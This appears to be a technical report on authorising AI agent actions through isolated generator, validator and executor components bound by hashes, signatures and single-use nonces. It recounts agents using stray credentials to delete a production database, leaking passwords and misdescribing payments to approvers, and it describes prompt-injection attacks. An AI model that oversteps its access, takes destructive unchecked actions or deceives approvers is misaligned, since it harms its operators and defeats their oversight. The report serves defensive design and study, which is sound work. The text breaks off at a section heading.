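# Cryptographic binding between isolated AI contexts for authorising actions

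## Proposing, approving and executing in separate contexts

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let its output send an email, change a file or move money. Cryptographic binding between isolated contexts is a way to build such an agent so that the part that proposes an action cannot carry it out. A separate validator must approve the exact action, and the component that executes it must first check a cryptographic proof of that approval. The idea predates AI. For example, many companies do not let the clerk who prepares a payment also release it.

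### An agent that holds its own credentials

Most agents instead receive a password, token or key from the operator at the start of a session and use it for every tool call until the session ends. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, argue that this merges two decisions that conventional security keeps separate, namely which action to take and whether anyone has authorised it. An attacker can misuse such an agent just by changing what it tries to do, because the credential works for whatever call comes next.

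An agent can cause damage even without an attacker. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes car-rental software. According to ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe*, the agent was doing routine work in a test environment when it found a mismatched credential and tried to fix the problem. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the account of Railway, the cloud provider that hosted the database. The agent found a long-lived access token on the user's machine and used it to call the deletion command. The token carried the widest permissions Railway offers. Railway's servers authenticated the request and ran it, as they would have for any script with the same token. When the founder questioned the agent, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment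 and had not checked. Railway later recovered the data.

*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) treats direct credentials of this kind as a breach of least privilege, the rule that a component should have only the permissions its job requires. The alternative is to divide the work among three components. The generator, a model or agent, proposes an action but is not trusted to authorise it. The validator, which may be a program, another model or a person, decides whether the action may run. The executor holds the real credentials, checks the approval and carries out the action.

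An agent might read an invoice and propose paying 4,200 dollars to supplier A. This example adapts one in *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026), where the agent emails such an invoice to an approver. An ordinary agent would read the invoice and call the bank with its own token. In the divided design, the generator has no bank token and can only produce a request that specifies the account, amount and invoice. The validator compares the request with the purchase order and the company's payment rules, and issues an approval if they agree. The executor checks that the approval matches the request and then calls the bank. If someone has hidden an instruction in the invoice to pay a different account, the generator may well propose that payment, but the proposal still has to pass the validator, which the generator does not control.

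The validator should not be able to execute actions either. In *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, each validator runs in a sandbox without write credentials or outbound network access, so a faulty validator can approve a bad change but can't make one itself. A trusted control program fetches the facts the validator needs beforehand and mounts them as read-only data. The validator returns a signed vote, and the system then destroys the sandbox.

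Delivering messages is a further ability, easily confused with approving. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) models a group of agents with three separate structures: who can deliver messages to whom, which sets of signers can authorise an action, and who can request it from a tool. An agent that forwards an approval of the 4,200-dollar payment has not itself approved the payment.

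### What isolation has to mean

In this report, an execution context is a running program or model session with its own memory, inputs, credentials and permissions. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for a formal record of everything relevant to judging an action: the user's prompt, the history, the agent's memory, the state of the environment, the authenticated sources and the permissions between sources. Judging an action requires this record because the same command to delete a file can be legitimate housekeeping or sabotage, depending on who asked and why. The validator makes that judgement, while isolation concerns only what one running component can do to another.

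A useful definition of isolation assumes that the generator is compromised. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) defines an agent's reach, R, as every position it controls: its memory, every tool it can invoke, every surface it can read or write, the machine it runs on, and any credential stored there. P is everything the approval depends on: the secrets that produce an approval, the validator's and executor's code and records, the channel that carries the decision, and the credentials that cause the effect. The generator is isolated when R and P have no element in common, and its one remaining ability is to submit proposals. In practice, checking for isolation means asking what a compromised generator could read, write, answer or call.

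Reading is the test that ordinary deployments fail most easily. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file, read through the machine's environment variables (settings the operating system passes to running programs) and exposed live passwords. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agents that buy and sell, warns that attackers can also cause such leaks by planting instructions that lead an agent with wallet credentials to reveal them.

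The executor's check does not stop an agent from leaking business data, so whether the agent should hold that data matters, as it does with keys. Ma and Schmid ran 24 attacked tasks with the check switched on but with protected data in the agent's own memory, and in 5 of them data leaked through messages between agents. When the agent received only reference numbers standing for the data, none leaked that way. The sample is small, but the leaks are easy to explain, because refusing a payment does not undo the disclosure of an account number that the agent has already passed on.

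A generator that can edit the validator's rules or its recorded decisions does not need the validator's key to get an action approved. *Who Holds the Pen?* (2026) describes a system called SpecHarness that restricts this kind of access. The agent may plan, write code and revise its work, but it cannot modify the ledger, insert validator results or authorise completion. Its claim to have met a requirement does not change the ledger.

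Answering means sending a message on the channel where the executor, or a person, expects the validator's decision. Kodathala and colleagues describe a case from *Agents of Chaos*, a two-week exercise in which researchers attacked working agents. Two agents correctly distrusted a suspicious email, but then tried to verify their owner by asking the owner's chat account to confirm its own identity. The attacker might have controlled that account too. A "yes" typed into the agent's own chat window has the same weakness, since the agent can also write there.

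The last test is what the generator can call. If it can reach the bank directly, or an interface that signs whatever it receives, it can bypass the validator. The Railway case shows how this can happen unintentionally. Railway's dashboard already gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the agent used the API, which deleted the same volume immediately. Security engineers call the missing property complete mediation, which means that every route to a protected effect has to pass through the check.

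### Four arrangements

Suppose a program gives a model the invoice and asks it to propose a payment, then asks the same model to check the proposal in a fresh conversation. The check may catch an error, and the second conversation need not contain the invoice's hidden line. But this separates neither keys nor authority. The program that runs both conversations holds the bank token in its memory and makes the bank call whichever conversation the request comes from. Moving a key into the second conversation would not help, because the model can repeat any text in its prompt. And if approval consists of the word "approved", the model can write that word in the first conversation too.

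The surrounding program can keep the two conversations apart, provided it works as intended and none of the generator's tools can affect it. The program is then the real boundary, and it would be just as strong if a few fixed rules replaced the second conversation. Zhu and colleagues compared the actions models request with those a fixed program permits. When the proof of authorisation was invalid, Nemotron 3 Super and Llama 4 Maverick still requested the protected action in 52.1% and 54.2% of trials. A deterministic check at the tool blocked all of these requests, as expected, since it rejects invalid proofs by construction. The request rates are more informative because they show how little protection the models' own restraint would have given.

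When two processes run on one host, the operating system gives each its own memory, but this does not protect their files. If both run under the same user account, a generator with a command line can usually read the validator's key file and edit its rules. Separate accounts with strict file permissions prevent this unless the generator gains administrator rights, which give it access to everything. Kodathala and colleagues therefore count the whole machine as within the agent's reach, and hold that a signing key on the agent's own host gives no independence from the agent. In their experiments, however, moving the approval to a second device added nothing measurable over a confirmation that trusted code displayed on the agent's host. They list compromise of the host as the condition under which the on-host version loses its independence, so the second device appears to protect only against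 that event.

Kodathala and colleagues choose two hosts for their own gateway, with the generator on one and the validator and executor on the other. A generator that takes over its entire machine still has only a network connection to the validator and executor, and can send only what their interfaces accept. This separation tends to fail when the two machines share something, such as an administrator password, a cloud account that controls both, or a system that installs software on both. It also tends to fail when there is a stray copy of a credential. Railway's servers were separate from the user's machine, but this gave no protection because the token on that machine worked for anyone who held it.

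An enclave is an area of memory that the hardware is meant to stop the rest of the machine, including the operating system, from reading or changing. Putting the validator and its key inside one closes off reading and writing, even when the generator runs on the same machine, as long as the hardware protection works. Whether answering and calling are also closed off depends on the program inside. The host still delivers all messages to the enclave, and can withhold, repeat or reorder them. If the program signs any payment it receives, a hostile generator can get a signature by requesting one, even though the key stays secret. The approval rule therefore has to be inside the enclave with the key, and the facts the rule uses need protection too. For example, checking supplier A's account number against a supplier list proves little if the generator's machine provides the list.

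### The cryptographic tools

Separated components have to authenticate one another's messages, which may pass through untrusted intermediaries. In AGENTCAP, the agent itself presents the approval along with its tool call, so the agent must not be able to create or alter approvals.

A hash is a short fingerprint of data, computed so that nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same hash. The program first writes the payment in a canonical encoding, a fixed format that gives each action exactly one sequence of bytes, shared with no other action. The widely used function SHA-256 then turns those bytes into a 256-bit number. Changing the amount from 4,200 to 42,000, or changing one digit of the account number, gives an unrelated hash. The hash identifies the payment but doesn't show that anybody approved it, because anyone can compute a hash.

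A commitment fixes a message in advance. One common construction takes a long random value r and a message m and publishes c = H(r ‖ m), where H is a hash function and ‖ means joining the two end to end. The author later opens the commitment by revealing r and m. Binding means that the author cannot open c as any other message, so a commitment to pay supplier A 4,200 dollars cannot be opened as a payment to supplier B. Hiding means that c reveals nothing about the payment until it is opened. Hiding requires the random value, because without it an outsider could hash every plausible amount and look for a match. Authorising a payment depends on binding, and needs hiding only when the details have to stay private for a time.

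A message authentication code, or MAC, is a tag computed from a message and a secret key. Ma and Schmid use HMAC-SHA256, a standard MAC, with a key that only their trusted components share. The generator can change the recipient after approval, but it cannot compute the matching tag. However, anyone who can check a MAC can also make one, so if the validator and executor share the key, an auditor who later examines the tag on the 4,200-dollar payment cannot tell which of them produced it.

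Digital signatures remove that ambiguity. The validator signs with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot create one. AGENTCAP signs its approvals with the Ed25519 scheme, and its executor can authenticate them without contacting the component that issued them. However, Regenscheid (2026), in slides on the plans of the US standards institute NIST, lists EdDSA, the family that includes Ed25519, as vulnerable to quantum computers, along with RSA and ECDSA. NIST's October 2026 road map, as described in MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines*, deprecates such schemes after 2030 and disallows them after 2035.

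Those dates may move. In December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though not in NIST's post-quantum standards, and described no immediate threat to the public. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* reports that NIST then promised a faster timetable but gave no dates. The article lists ML-DSA and the hash-based SLH-DSA as the replacement signatures. Anyone who broke the validator's signature scheme could forge approvals that the executor would accept, so a system built now has good reason to start with one of the replacements. MACs are less exposed, because NIST's plan keeps its approved symmetric methods, which use a shared secret key.

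Suppose the validator signs only "pay supplier A 4,200 dollars". The signature is still valid after the payment, so the generator could present it again and have supplier A paid twice, which is called a replay. To prevent this, the validator can include a nonce, a value used only once, in the signed approval. The executor records the nonce when it pays and refuses any later request that reuses it. The nonce prevents replay only if the executor keeps this record.

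Attestation is signed evidence from hardware or a platform about which software is running and which key it holds. A signature on the invoice payment shows only that some holder of the key signed it. Attestation can link the key to a particular payment-checking program, identified by its hash, but it doesn't show that the program's rules are good.

### The threat model

How much isolation a system needs depends on what its designers think could go wrong with the generator. The least pessimistic of three views is that it makes mistakes. Lobstar Wilde, an agent with its own cryptocurrency wallet, lost its conversation history when its owner restarted it after an error, as the owner relates in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend* (pashpashpash). According to SolanaFloor, the agent then bought a small number of tokens, saw 52 million in its wallet, assumed they were all from the new purchase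 and sent the whole balance to a stranger. No one had attacked it. A separate executor would have helped only if the validator had a rule that the transfer broke, such as a spending limit.

Someone else can also steer the generator by planting text, which is known as prompt injection. Siu and colleagues define the indirect form as one where the agent follows instructions from an unauthorised source and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. The hidden line in the invoice meets both conditions. In the direct form, an authorised user gives an instruction that conflicts with higher-ranking ones, such as those of the system's operator. In either case, the software around the model still works as written.

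Ma and Schmid make the most severe assumption, that the compromised runtime is hostile throughout. It may invent requests, change recipients, replay old approvals, mix up sessions and guess at reference numbers. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) similarly treats the governed agent itself, or an attacker who has subverted it, as the adversary. A design that is secure under this assumption is also secure under the milder ones, because its guarantee doesn't depend on the generator behaving well. The four questions about isolation are based on this assumption.

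The design assumes that the executor, its credentials and its record of used approvals can be trusted, along with the validator's signing key and the code that uses it. Under these assumptions, the executor carries out no protected action that the validator has not approved. The validator can still misjudge a request and issue a valid approval for a bad payment. A hostile generator can also refuse to work or overwhelm the validator with requests.

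The published designs leave out other dangers too. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* excludes collusion between agents, side channels (such as leaks through timing or power use) and tampering with the software supply chain. Kodathala and colleagues exclude escapes from the agent's sandbox that reach a protected resource without passing through their gateway, and Ma and Schmid assume complete mediation, meaning that every access to a protected resource is checked. That assumption can fail unnoticed. If a working bank token were left in a configuration file on the generator's machine, the generator could pay anyone without compromising any of the system's keys or signatures.

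## How an approval is tied to one exact action

Suppose the validator has approved a payment of 4,200 dollars to supplier A, and the executor now receives a request to pay. The executor has to establish that this is the request the validator approved, and it can't take the generator's word for it. The solution is to put a fingerprint of the complete request inside the approval, and to have the executor compute the fingerprint again from whatever it is about to carry out. Ma and Schmid set this out in PREVIEW-COMMIT, the protocol at the centre of their SecureClaw system. The steps here follow theirs, with a digital signature in place of their MACs. ("Commit" is the database term for carrying out an operation, and has no connection with cryptographic commitments.)

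### From proposal to execution

The generator proposes an action and its inputs, in this case a bank payment, supplier A's account number, the amount and the invoice's reference. A trusted gateway, a program between the generator and the validator, then adds the facts that a compromised generator could misstate. These include the authenticated user for whom the agent is working, the session the request came from and the version of the invoice. If the generator could fill in the user itself, it could name a finance director with a higher payment limit. The result is a complete request:

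x = (action, inputs, caller, session, context)

The context holds everything else that can change what happens, such as the currency. Some facts can't be independently verified. In ASU (Agent Step-Up), a gateway built by Kodathala and colleagues, only the agent can report whether a person's message prompted the call. The approval screen therefore marks that field as unverified, and they don't count it as a defence.

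The gateway next writes x in its canonical encoding, C(x). In JSON, a common text format for structured data, the payment might look like this:

`{"action":"bank_payment","amount_cents":420000,"caller":"user-7","currency":"USD","invoice":"INV_42","invoice_version":3,"payee_account":"A-10093","session":"s-118"}`

It then computes the fingerprint, where H is a hash function such as SHA-256:

h = H(C(x))

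The validator needs the complete request as well as its hash, h, because it can't tell from a hash whether the payment is due. In SecureClaw the gateway computes h and the validator relies on it, which is reasonable because the gateway is already trusted in that design. If the validator can't trust whoever computed the hash, it should compute the hash itself from the request it has read, so that it doesn't check one payment and sign the hash of another.

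If the payment satisfies the rules, the validator writes an approval A and signs it with its private key sk:

A = (h, policy version, audience, session, nonce, expiry)

σ = Sign(sk, C(A))

The approval and its signature σ can travel to the executor by any path, including through the generator. The executor takes the request it is about to carry out, x′, encodes and hashes it, and goes ahead only if both of these conditions hold and the other fields of the approval are in order:

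Verify(pk, C(A), σ) = true

H(C(x′)) = h

Here pk is the validator's public key. If any check fails, the executor refuses to act. SecureClaw chooses each refusal from a fixed set of messages that give a coarse reason and a safe next step, such as saving a draft for someone to confirm. Ma and Schmid ran 50 tasks from Agent Security Bench, a collection of attacks on agents, with and without these hints. The hints raised the share of tasks completed from 70% to 86%, and no attack succeeded either way.

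SecureClaw differs from this outline by using its secret MAC key k for the fingerprint, HMAC-SHA256(k, C(x)), and a different key for the tag that authenticates the approval. With separate keys, a tag made for one purpose can't pass as one made for the other.

ASU also stores the encoded request when it asks for approval and later runs that stored copy, so nothing the agent sends afterwards can change what runs. If the agent resubmits the arguments and their hash differs, the gateway returns an error and runs nothing.

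### What the approval has to contain

An approval containing only the hash would be valid for any executor that accepted the validator's key, and would never expire. The other fields limit where, when and how often it can be used.

| Field | What the executor compares it with | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Action hash | The hash of the request about to run | The approval fits any action |
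| Policy version | The rules now in force | An approval made under an old spending limit outlives the limit |
| Audience | The executor's own identity | An approval meant for a test system works at the real bank |
| Session | The session the request arrived in | One user's approval works in another user's session |
| Nonce | The record of nonces already spent | Supplier A receives the payment twice |
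| Expiry | The current time | An approval from March still works in November |

Designers can put these fields inside the hashed request or beside the hash. Ma and Schmid put the session, the caller and the policy version inside, so that a change to any of them changes h. In ASU's mode where a separate service carries out the action, the gateway signs a short-lived token containing the hash, the audience, the expiry time and a unique identifier as separate fields. Both arrangements protect the fields, but separate fields make refusals easier to diagnose because a hash mismatch doesn't show which part of the request differed.

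The executor must also get the values it checks the approval against from a trusted source. If it takes the current session from the generator's message, it is checking the approval against a value the generator controls.

### Changing the payment after approval

If the generator raises the amount to 42,000 dollars after getting the approval, the encoding contains 4200000 instead of 420000. The executor's hash then no longer equals h, so the executor refuses the payment. The check also fails if the generator changes one digit of the account number. If the encoding held only the supplier's name and the bank looked up the account elsewhere, a changed account number would pass the check, so the encoding must include the account number that determines where the money goes.

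The generator could also replace h in the approval with the hash of the new payment. The two hashes would then match, but the signature check would fail because the validator signed the old value. The generator has no key to sign the new one.

It can still submit the 42,000-dollar payment as a new proposal, but the validator rejects it because the purchase order is for 4,200 dollars.

### Writing an action as bytes

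All of this depends on the encoding, because JSON allows the same data to be written in many ways. AegisAgent's *ADR-0003* (2026), a design note from a small open-source project, lists the usual sources of variation: field order, white space, number format and how programs write special characters. The project has separate implementations in Python, Go, TypeScript and Rust, and approvals work across them only if all four produce identical bytes for the same action. A published standard, RFC 8785, fixes these choices for JSON, and ASU uses it.

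Microsoft's ADR 0030 is a design record for approvals in the Agent Governance Toolkit, open-source security software for agents that Microsoft released in April 2026 with the post *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit*. Kodathala and colleagues ran the code and found the design the strongest they tested, apart from their own. Its hash covers the whole action, and it rejected requests that had changed after approval. But it writes decimal numbers as Python does, which differs in places from RFC 8785, so three of five sample numbers would hash differently in a checker written in another language.

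If an amount of 4,200 dollars is stored as a decimal number, Python writes it as `4200.0`, but RFC 8785 requires `4200`. A validator using one form and an executor using the other would compute different hashes for the same payment, and the executor would refuse it even though the validator had approved it. The payment would be late, but no unauthorised money would leave the company's account. Designers can avoid the problem by writing amounts as whole cents. The Agent Payments Protocol, a Google specification for purchases by agents, similarly uses a single integer field for the amount.

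The opposite error, where two different actions produce the same bytes, is the dangerous one. Suppose a program joins the account number to the amount. Account 12 with an amount of 3,400 gives 123400, and so does account 123 with an amount of 400, so an approval for either payment would match the other. Labelled fields with clear boundaries prevent this. For the same reason, ASU encodes the message that the approver's device signs as a JSON object with named fields, and includes a fixed label that marks it as an ASU approval.

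Leaving out a field has the same effect as recording it imprecisely. IETF's *Acta Signed Receipts* (2026), an individual proposal and not an adopted standard, defines an action reference as the SHA-256 hash of the agent's identity, the type of action, the required permission and the time. That is enough for its purpose, which is to let two systems recognise that they are judging the same action. It would be far too little to base an approval on, because two payments requested by the same agent at the same moment would share a reference even if their amounts and payees differed.

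ASU guards against omissions by giving each known tool a closed list of permitted arguments with declared types. It denies any call with an argument not on the list, allows at most one amount and one currency, and never adds amounts together. Before hashing, it converts values to a standard form, for example by making file paths absolute and putting email addresses in lower case. This can merge values that another system treats as different, which is harmless if the executor runs the converted version, as ASU does. An executor that checked the converted version but sent the original could carry out a different action from the one approved.

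One hash over the whole action also prevents the generator from assembling a call out of permissions meant for different calls. In *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) studies agents whose inputs come from sources with different levels of authority. A log from a failed software build may properly supply the path of the file to repair, but it should not affect which tool the agent uses or count as approval for the change. The proposed gate therefore requires authority for each protected field, for the exact effect, and for making the call at all, and all three must refer to the same canonical action. In 400 trials with coding agents, no call escaped these checks, and the agents completed 231 tasks safely.

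### When a plain hash is enough

A plain hash is enough when everyone who sees it is also allowed to see the payment. This is normally the case inside a company, where the validator and the executor both need the full request.

If the hash goes into a public log or passes through an outside firm, outsiders may be able to work out the payment details from it. A company with 500 suppliers that pays any sum up to 100,000 dollars has about five billion possible combinations of payee and amount, counting in whole cents. An ordinary computer can hash all of them in minutes, so somebody who knew the remaining fields could recover the payee and the amount by finding the combination that matches the hash.

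A hiding commitment, c = H(r ‖ C(x)), prevents this guessing when r is a fresh random value of, say, 256 bits. The approval contains c in place of h, and the executor receives r over a private channel so that it can recompute c. A nonce printed openly in the approval can't replace r, because the outsider would include it in each guess.

SecureClaw's keyed fingerprint gives similar privacy without an extra random value for each request, because an outsider without the key can't test guesses. But an outside auditor can't check the fingerprint either. With a commitment, the company can reveal r and the payment to one auditor and leave the rest of the log unreadable.

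### The guarantee and its six premises

The protocol aims at the guarantee that if an action ran, the validator approved that action. It follows from six premises.

1. **No other route.** The executor is the only way to reach the protected effect.
2. **Unambiguous encoding.** Actions with different effects never have the same encoding.
3. **Collision-resistant hashing.** Nobody can find two encodings with the same hash.
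4. **Unforgeable approvals.** Only the validator can produce a valid approval, and its key is out of the generator's reach.
5. **Comparison with what runs.** The executor hashes the very request that it carries out, and checks the result against a valid approval.
6. **Single use.** The executor accepts each approval at most once.

Suppose an action x ran. Only the executor can run actions, so it must have run x, after finding a valid approval containing H(C(x)). The validator must have issued that approval, since nobody else could, for some action y with H(C(y)) = H(C(x)). Because nobody can find two encodings with the same hash, C(y) = C(x). Because the encoding is unambiguous, y and x have the same effect, so the validator approved the action that ran.

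Single use keeps the number of payments from exceeding the number of approvals. Without it, that chain would still ensure that every payment matched one the validator had approved, but supplier A might receive the money three times.

The argument fails at its first step if there is another way to produce the effect, such as a stray bank token. If an ambiguous encoding gives two different payments the same hash, all the executor's checks pass and the logs show no error.

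The hash has to withstand an attacker who chooses both messages. A hostile generator could look for a harmless payment and a harmful one with the same hash, get the harmless one approved and present the harmful one to the executor. Finding such a pair for SHA-256 by trial would take about 2^128 attempts, which is far beyond any computer. Shortening the hash to 64 bits to save space would reduce that to about 2^32, or four billion, which is easy. SecureClaw's secret key helps too, because the generator can't compute fingerprints on its own machine and would have to send every attempt through the gateway.

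The executor cannot detect a forged approval, since it has no other evidence of what the validator decided. The usual danger is a poorly protected key, but the signature scheme can also fail. The weaknesses that Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed in December are in the mathematics of the affected schemes. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

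The check that agent software most often lacks is whether the action it runs matches the one approved. Kodathala and colleagues examined how popular frameworks for building agents pause for approval. Of the eight cases where they could measure whether the approval was tied to the action, three tied it properly, one did so partly, and four allowed the arguments to change between approval and execution. LangGraph and Agno, for instance, ran whatever arguments the saved session contained when it resumed. These frameworks record an approval as a simple flag, so they have no hash to compare. By contrast, the OpenAI Agents SDK rejected a resumed run if the arguments had changed.

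In simulations, when an approval covered only a session, a compromised agent could substitute different arguments every time, but it never succeeded when the gateway tied the approval to the exact call. These results follow from the reasoning behind the design, so they mainly confirm that the software works as designed.

### SecureClaw's theorem and tests

Ma and Schmid prove a version of this guarantee, which they call Theorem 1. They describe a game in which an attacker controls the agent entirely. The attacker may ask for as many approvals as it likes and send the executor any requests it likes. It wins if the executor ever accepts a request without an approval, accepts an approval for a different request, or accepts the same approval twice. The theorem bounds the chance of this for any attacker with realistic computing power:

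Pr[attacker wins] ≤ Adv(MAC) + ε(q)

Adv(MAC) is the chance of forging a tag without the key. ε(q) is the chance that two different encodings share a fingerprint after the system has computed q of them. If the fingerprints behave like random 256-bit numbers, ε(q) is about q²/2^257. After 2^60 requests, or roughly a billion billion, ε(q) is about 2^-137.

The proof first excludes cases where a tag is forged, which gives the first term, and then cases where two different encodings have the same fingerprint, which gives the second. In all remaining cases, the executor accepts only requests that the validator approved with the same encoding.

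The theorem has eight premises, divided a little differently from the six above. The MAC must resist forgery, and fingerprints must rarely collide. The encoding must be the same at the gateway and the executor, and must include every field that can change the effect. The executor must enforce time limits and record a spent approval in one indivisible step that survives a crash. Any confirmation by a person must refer to the same request, and every protected effect must go through the executor. The comparison with what runs is not a separate premise, because the game defines the executor as a program that makes this comparison.

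The formula includes only the cryptographic premises. The other premises either hold for an installation or don't, and no probability covers the case where they fail. If a programmer leaves the currency out of the encoding, the theorem doesn't apply to that system, and an attacker may be able to win every time. So a tiny bound is weak evidence that a particular installation is secure until somebody has checked its encoding and its routes to the bank.

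Ma and Schmid tested part of this by sending 29 requests directly to the executor, without a language model in between. The executor refused all 25 hostile requests, which included altered recipients, damaged tags, expired approvals, approvals from other sessions and approvals that had already been used. It accepted the four legitimate requests, so it was not stopping attacks simply by refusing everything. In a separate payment example, the executor blocked four unauthorised transfers, all of which went through when the researchers switched the check off.

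The system's designers also wrote these tests, so the tests cover the failures the designers had thought of. The 25 cases support the claim that the code follows the protocol, but they can't rule out an encoding error in an untested field.

A broader test used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do banking, messaging, travel and office tasks while reading text that contains planted instructions. Without a defence, 31.5% of 629 attacks succeeded. With SecureClaw, four (0.64%) did. In three of the four, the rules allowed that kind of action but didn't restrict whom it could involve, and the attacker chose the person or account. In the fourth, the agent applied a permitted action to the wrong object. In all four cases, the executor carried out exactly what the validator had approved, so a better fingerprint wouldn't have stopped the attacks. Ma and Schmid suggest more detailed rules about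 people and objects.

The same runs included *Faramesh* (2026), a rival system that also works at the point of execution. It authorises canonical actions at a boundary that agents are not supposed to be able to bypass, yet 22.9% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded against it. Ma and Schmid supplied the policies for that comparison, so the gap is weak evidence of which system is better built. It does suggest that much of SecureClaw's low attack success rate comes from its rules and its handling of data, and that binding alone would not have achieved it.

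SecureClaw also lowered the agent's success rate on AgentDojo tasks without an attack, from 70.1% to 60.8%. Under attack, the rate rose from 47.2% to 56.6%, presumably because the planted instructions disrupted less of the agent's work. When the design required a person to confirm a request, the benchmark software confirmed it automatically if the rules already allowed it. The figures therefore exclude any benefit from mistakes that a person might have caught.

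The main results come from a July 2024 version of GPT-4o mini. The executor's checks don't involve the model, so its refusal of the 25 hostile requests should carry over to any agent, but the success rates on AgentDojo may not. A newer model might ignore more of the planted instructions, but if an attacker did manage to steer it, it might also be better at finding harmful actions within the rules. Ma and Schmid also ran five model versions on Agent Security Bench. None of the 2,000 attacks on each version succeeded, and the agents still completed between 83.6% and 94.2% of the tasks.

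The delay is small compared with the 500 to 2,000 milliseconds a language model typically needs to respond. A policy check took about 15 milliseconds on average, or 149 when two separate services evaluated the policy so that neither saw the whole request. But all the components ran on one desktop computer, and most of the measured requests stopped at the policy check, so a real installation would add network delays and the time of the action itself. ASU's figures are of the same order. Its gateway took 3.5 milliseconds to answer a call that needed approval and 3.4 to verify the approval, again without network delays. If the validator is a person, the wait for an answer will be far longer.

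### The machine-checked proofs

Ma and Schmid wrote their proof by hand. In October 2026 Kodathala and colleagues published computer-checked proofs about ASU, using Tamarin, a program for analysing security protocols. The researcher describes the protocol as a set of rules, and Tamarin searches for any sequence of steps that violates a stated property, with no limit on the number of sessions. It either proves that none exists or produces an attack.

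In this model the agent is the attacker. It chooses every call and every explanation, sees everything the gateway returns and can send any message to the gateway. The validator is a person who reads a description of the action on a phone and approves it with a passkey, a private key that the phone keeps. The central result is that if an action ran under an approval, the person had approved that same action beforehand. It depends on three hypotheses:

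- **H1:** The person decides from the trusted description of the action, and ignores the agent's own explanation.
- **H2:** Only the holder of the phone can register the first passkey for an account.
- **H3:** The web page that asks for the signature shows the same action that it gives the phone to sign.

The last is necessary because a passkey signs data without displaying it. The person sees only what the page shows.

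Kodathala and colleagues then removed the hypotheses one at a time, and Tamarin found an attack in each case. Without H1, the agent describes a payment of 500 to an attacker as a payment of 5 to Alice, and the person approves it. The signature is valid for the true payment, which the person did not mean to approve. Without H2, the agent registers its own passkey and approves its own calls. Without H3, a dishonest page shows one action and gets a signature on another.

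Some properties don't need all three assumptions. H2 alone is enough to show that the phone signed the hash of the action that ran, and none of the three is needed to show that each approval leads to at most one execution. This separates what the signature secures from what depends on a person's attention. When the validator is a program, H1 and H3 become a requirement that it judge the same data it signs. A designer can enforce this requirement in code, but it remains an assumption when the validator is a person.

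The same method shows which parts of the design provide which guarantees. When the approval didn't name the action, Tamarin found that the agent could get a different action executed, although each approval still worked only once. When the researchers removed the step that marks an approval as used, approvals could be reused, but the other guarantees held. Replacing the signature with a MAC left the binding intact, but an outsider could no longer tell who had approved the action. Tamarin checked 53 statements about ASU and its variants, and every result matched what the researchers had expected, including for the statements they expected to be false.

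Tamarin analyses the rules, not the 5,600 lines of Python that implement the gateway. It treats the hash as perfect, and the model assumes that different actions have different encodings, so Tamarin would miss a mistake like the number format in ADR 0030. Ma and Schmid's theorem also assumes a correct encoding, but it quantifies the chance that the hash or the MAC fails.

Kodathala and colleagues also left nonces and expiry times out of the model, because each approval already has a fresh identifier that distinguishes it from the others. A rule in Tamarin takes effect as a single step, so the proof of single use rests on the assumption that the gateway can mark an approval as spent without a crash or a second request getting in between.

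## Keeping an approval fresh and usable only once

A valid signature and a matching hash show that the validator approved this exact payment at some point. The executor must also check that it should still make the payment and that it hasn't already done so. The facts behind an approval can change before the executor uses it, and the executor can crash halfway through a payment.

### Four separate conditions

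An approval is usable if it has not expired, nobody has used it, it belongs to the current session and it still suits the state of the world. Any one of these conditions can fail while the others hold. For example, an approval that the executor used a minute ago may not expire for another ten minutes, and an unused one may come from another employee's session.

Changes in the world are the easiest to miss. Suppose the validator approves the 4,200-dollar payment to supplier A at 10:00, and the approval expires at 10:15. At 10:05 the purchasing manager cancels the order because the goods arrived damaged. The request reaches the executor at 10:06. The approval has not expired or been used, and the session and hash match, but the company no longer owes the money.

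*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives a case where only the permission changes. An owner approves a software deployment and then withdraws the approval. The software, its destination and its specification stay the same, so a check on their version still passes, and the service deploys the software without permission.

### Expiry and single use

Expiry limits how long an outdated approval stays dangerous, and the executor's record of spent nonces prevents reuse before the approval expires. Expiry also keeps that record short, because the executor refuses expired approvals anyway and can delete their nonces after a small margin for clock error.

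The executor must check that a nonce is unused and mark it as used in one indivisible step, known as atomic consumption. Suppose two copies of the executor receive the same approval at the same moment. If checking and marking are separate steps, both copies may find the nonce unused and both may pay. A database can prevent this with a single instruction that marks the nonce as used only if it is still unused, so only one copy succeeds. The copies must also share one record of used nonces, because otherwise each would accept the approval once.

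*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* measured the effect of not making approvals single-use. An earlier version of its system let an agent reuse an approval, and it blocked 77.8% of replay attempts. Once approvals were single-use, it blocked 100%. These percentages rest on few cases, since replays were only some of the benchmark's 31 cases of tampering after approval. How the fault was found may matter more. The log showed an ordinary verdict, and the fault was revealed only when a test presented a used approval again.

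In the corrected system, the executor itself records that an approval has been used, because a separate reporting step could fail and leave the approval usable. Before it was fixed, the log lost 9.66% of records when two programs wrote to it at once and 31.32% when eight did. Losing the record of a used approval would make that approval usable again. Locking the file and forcing each write to disk reduced the loss to zero but made each write about 4.5 times slower.

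### Restoring a saved state

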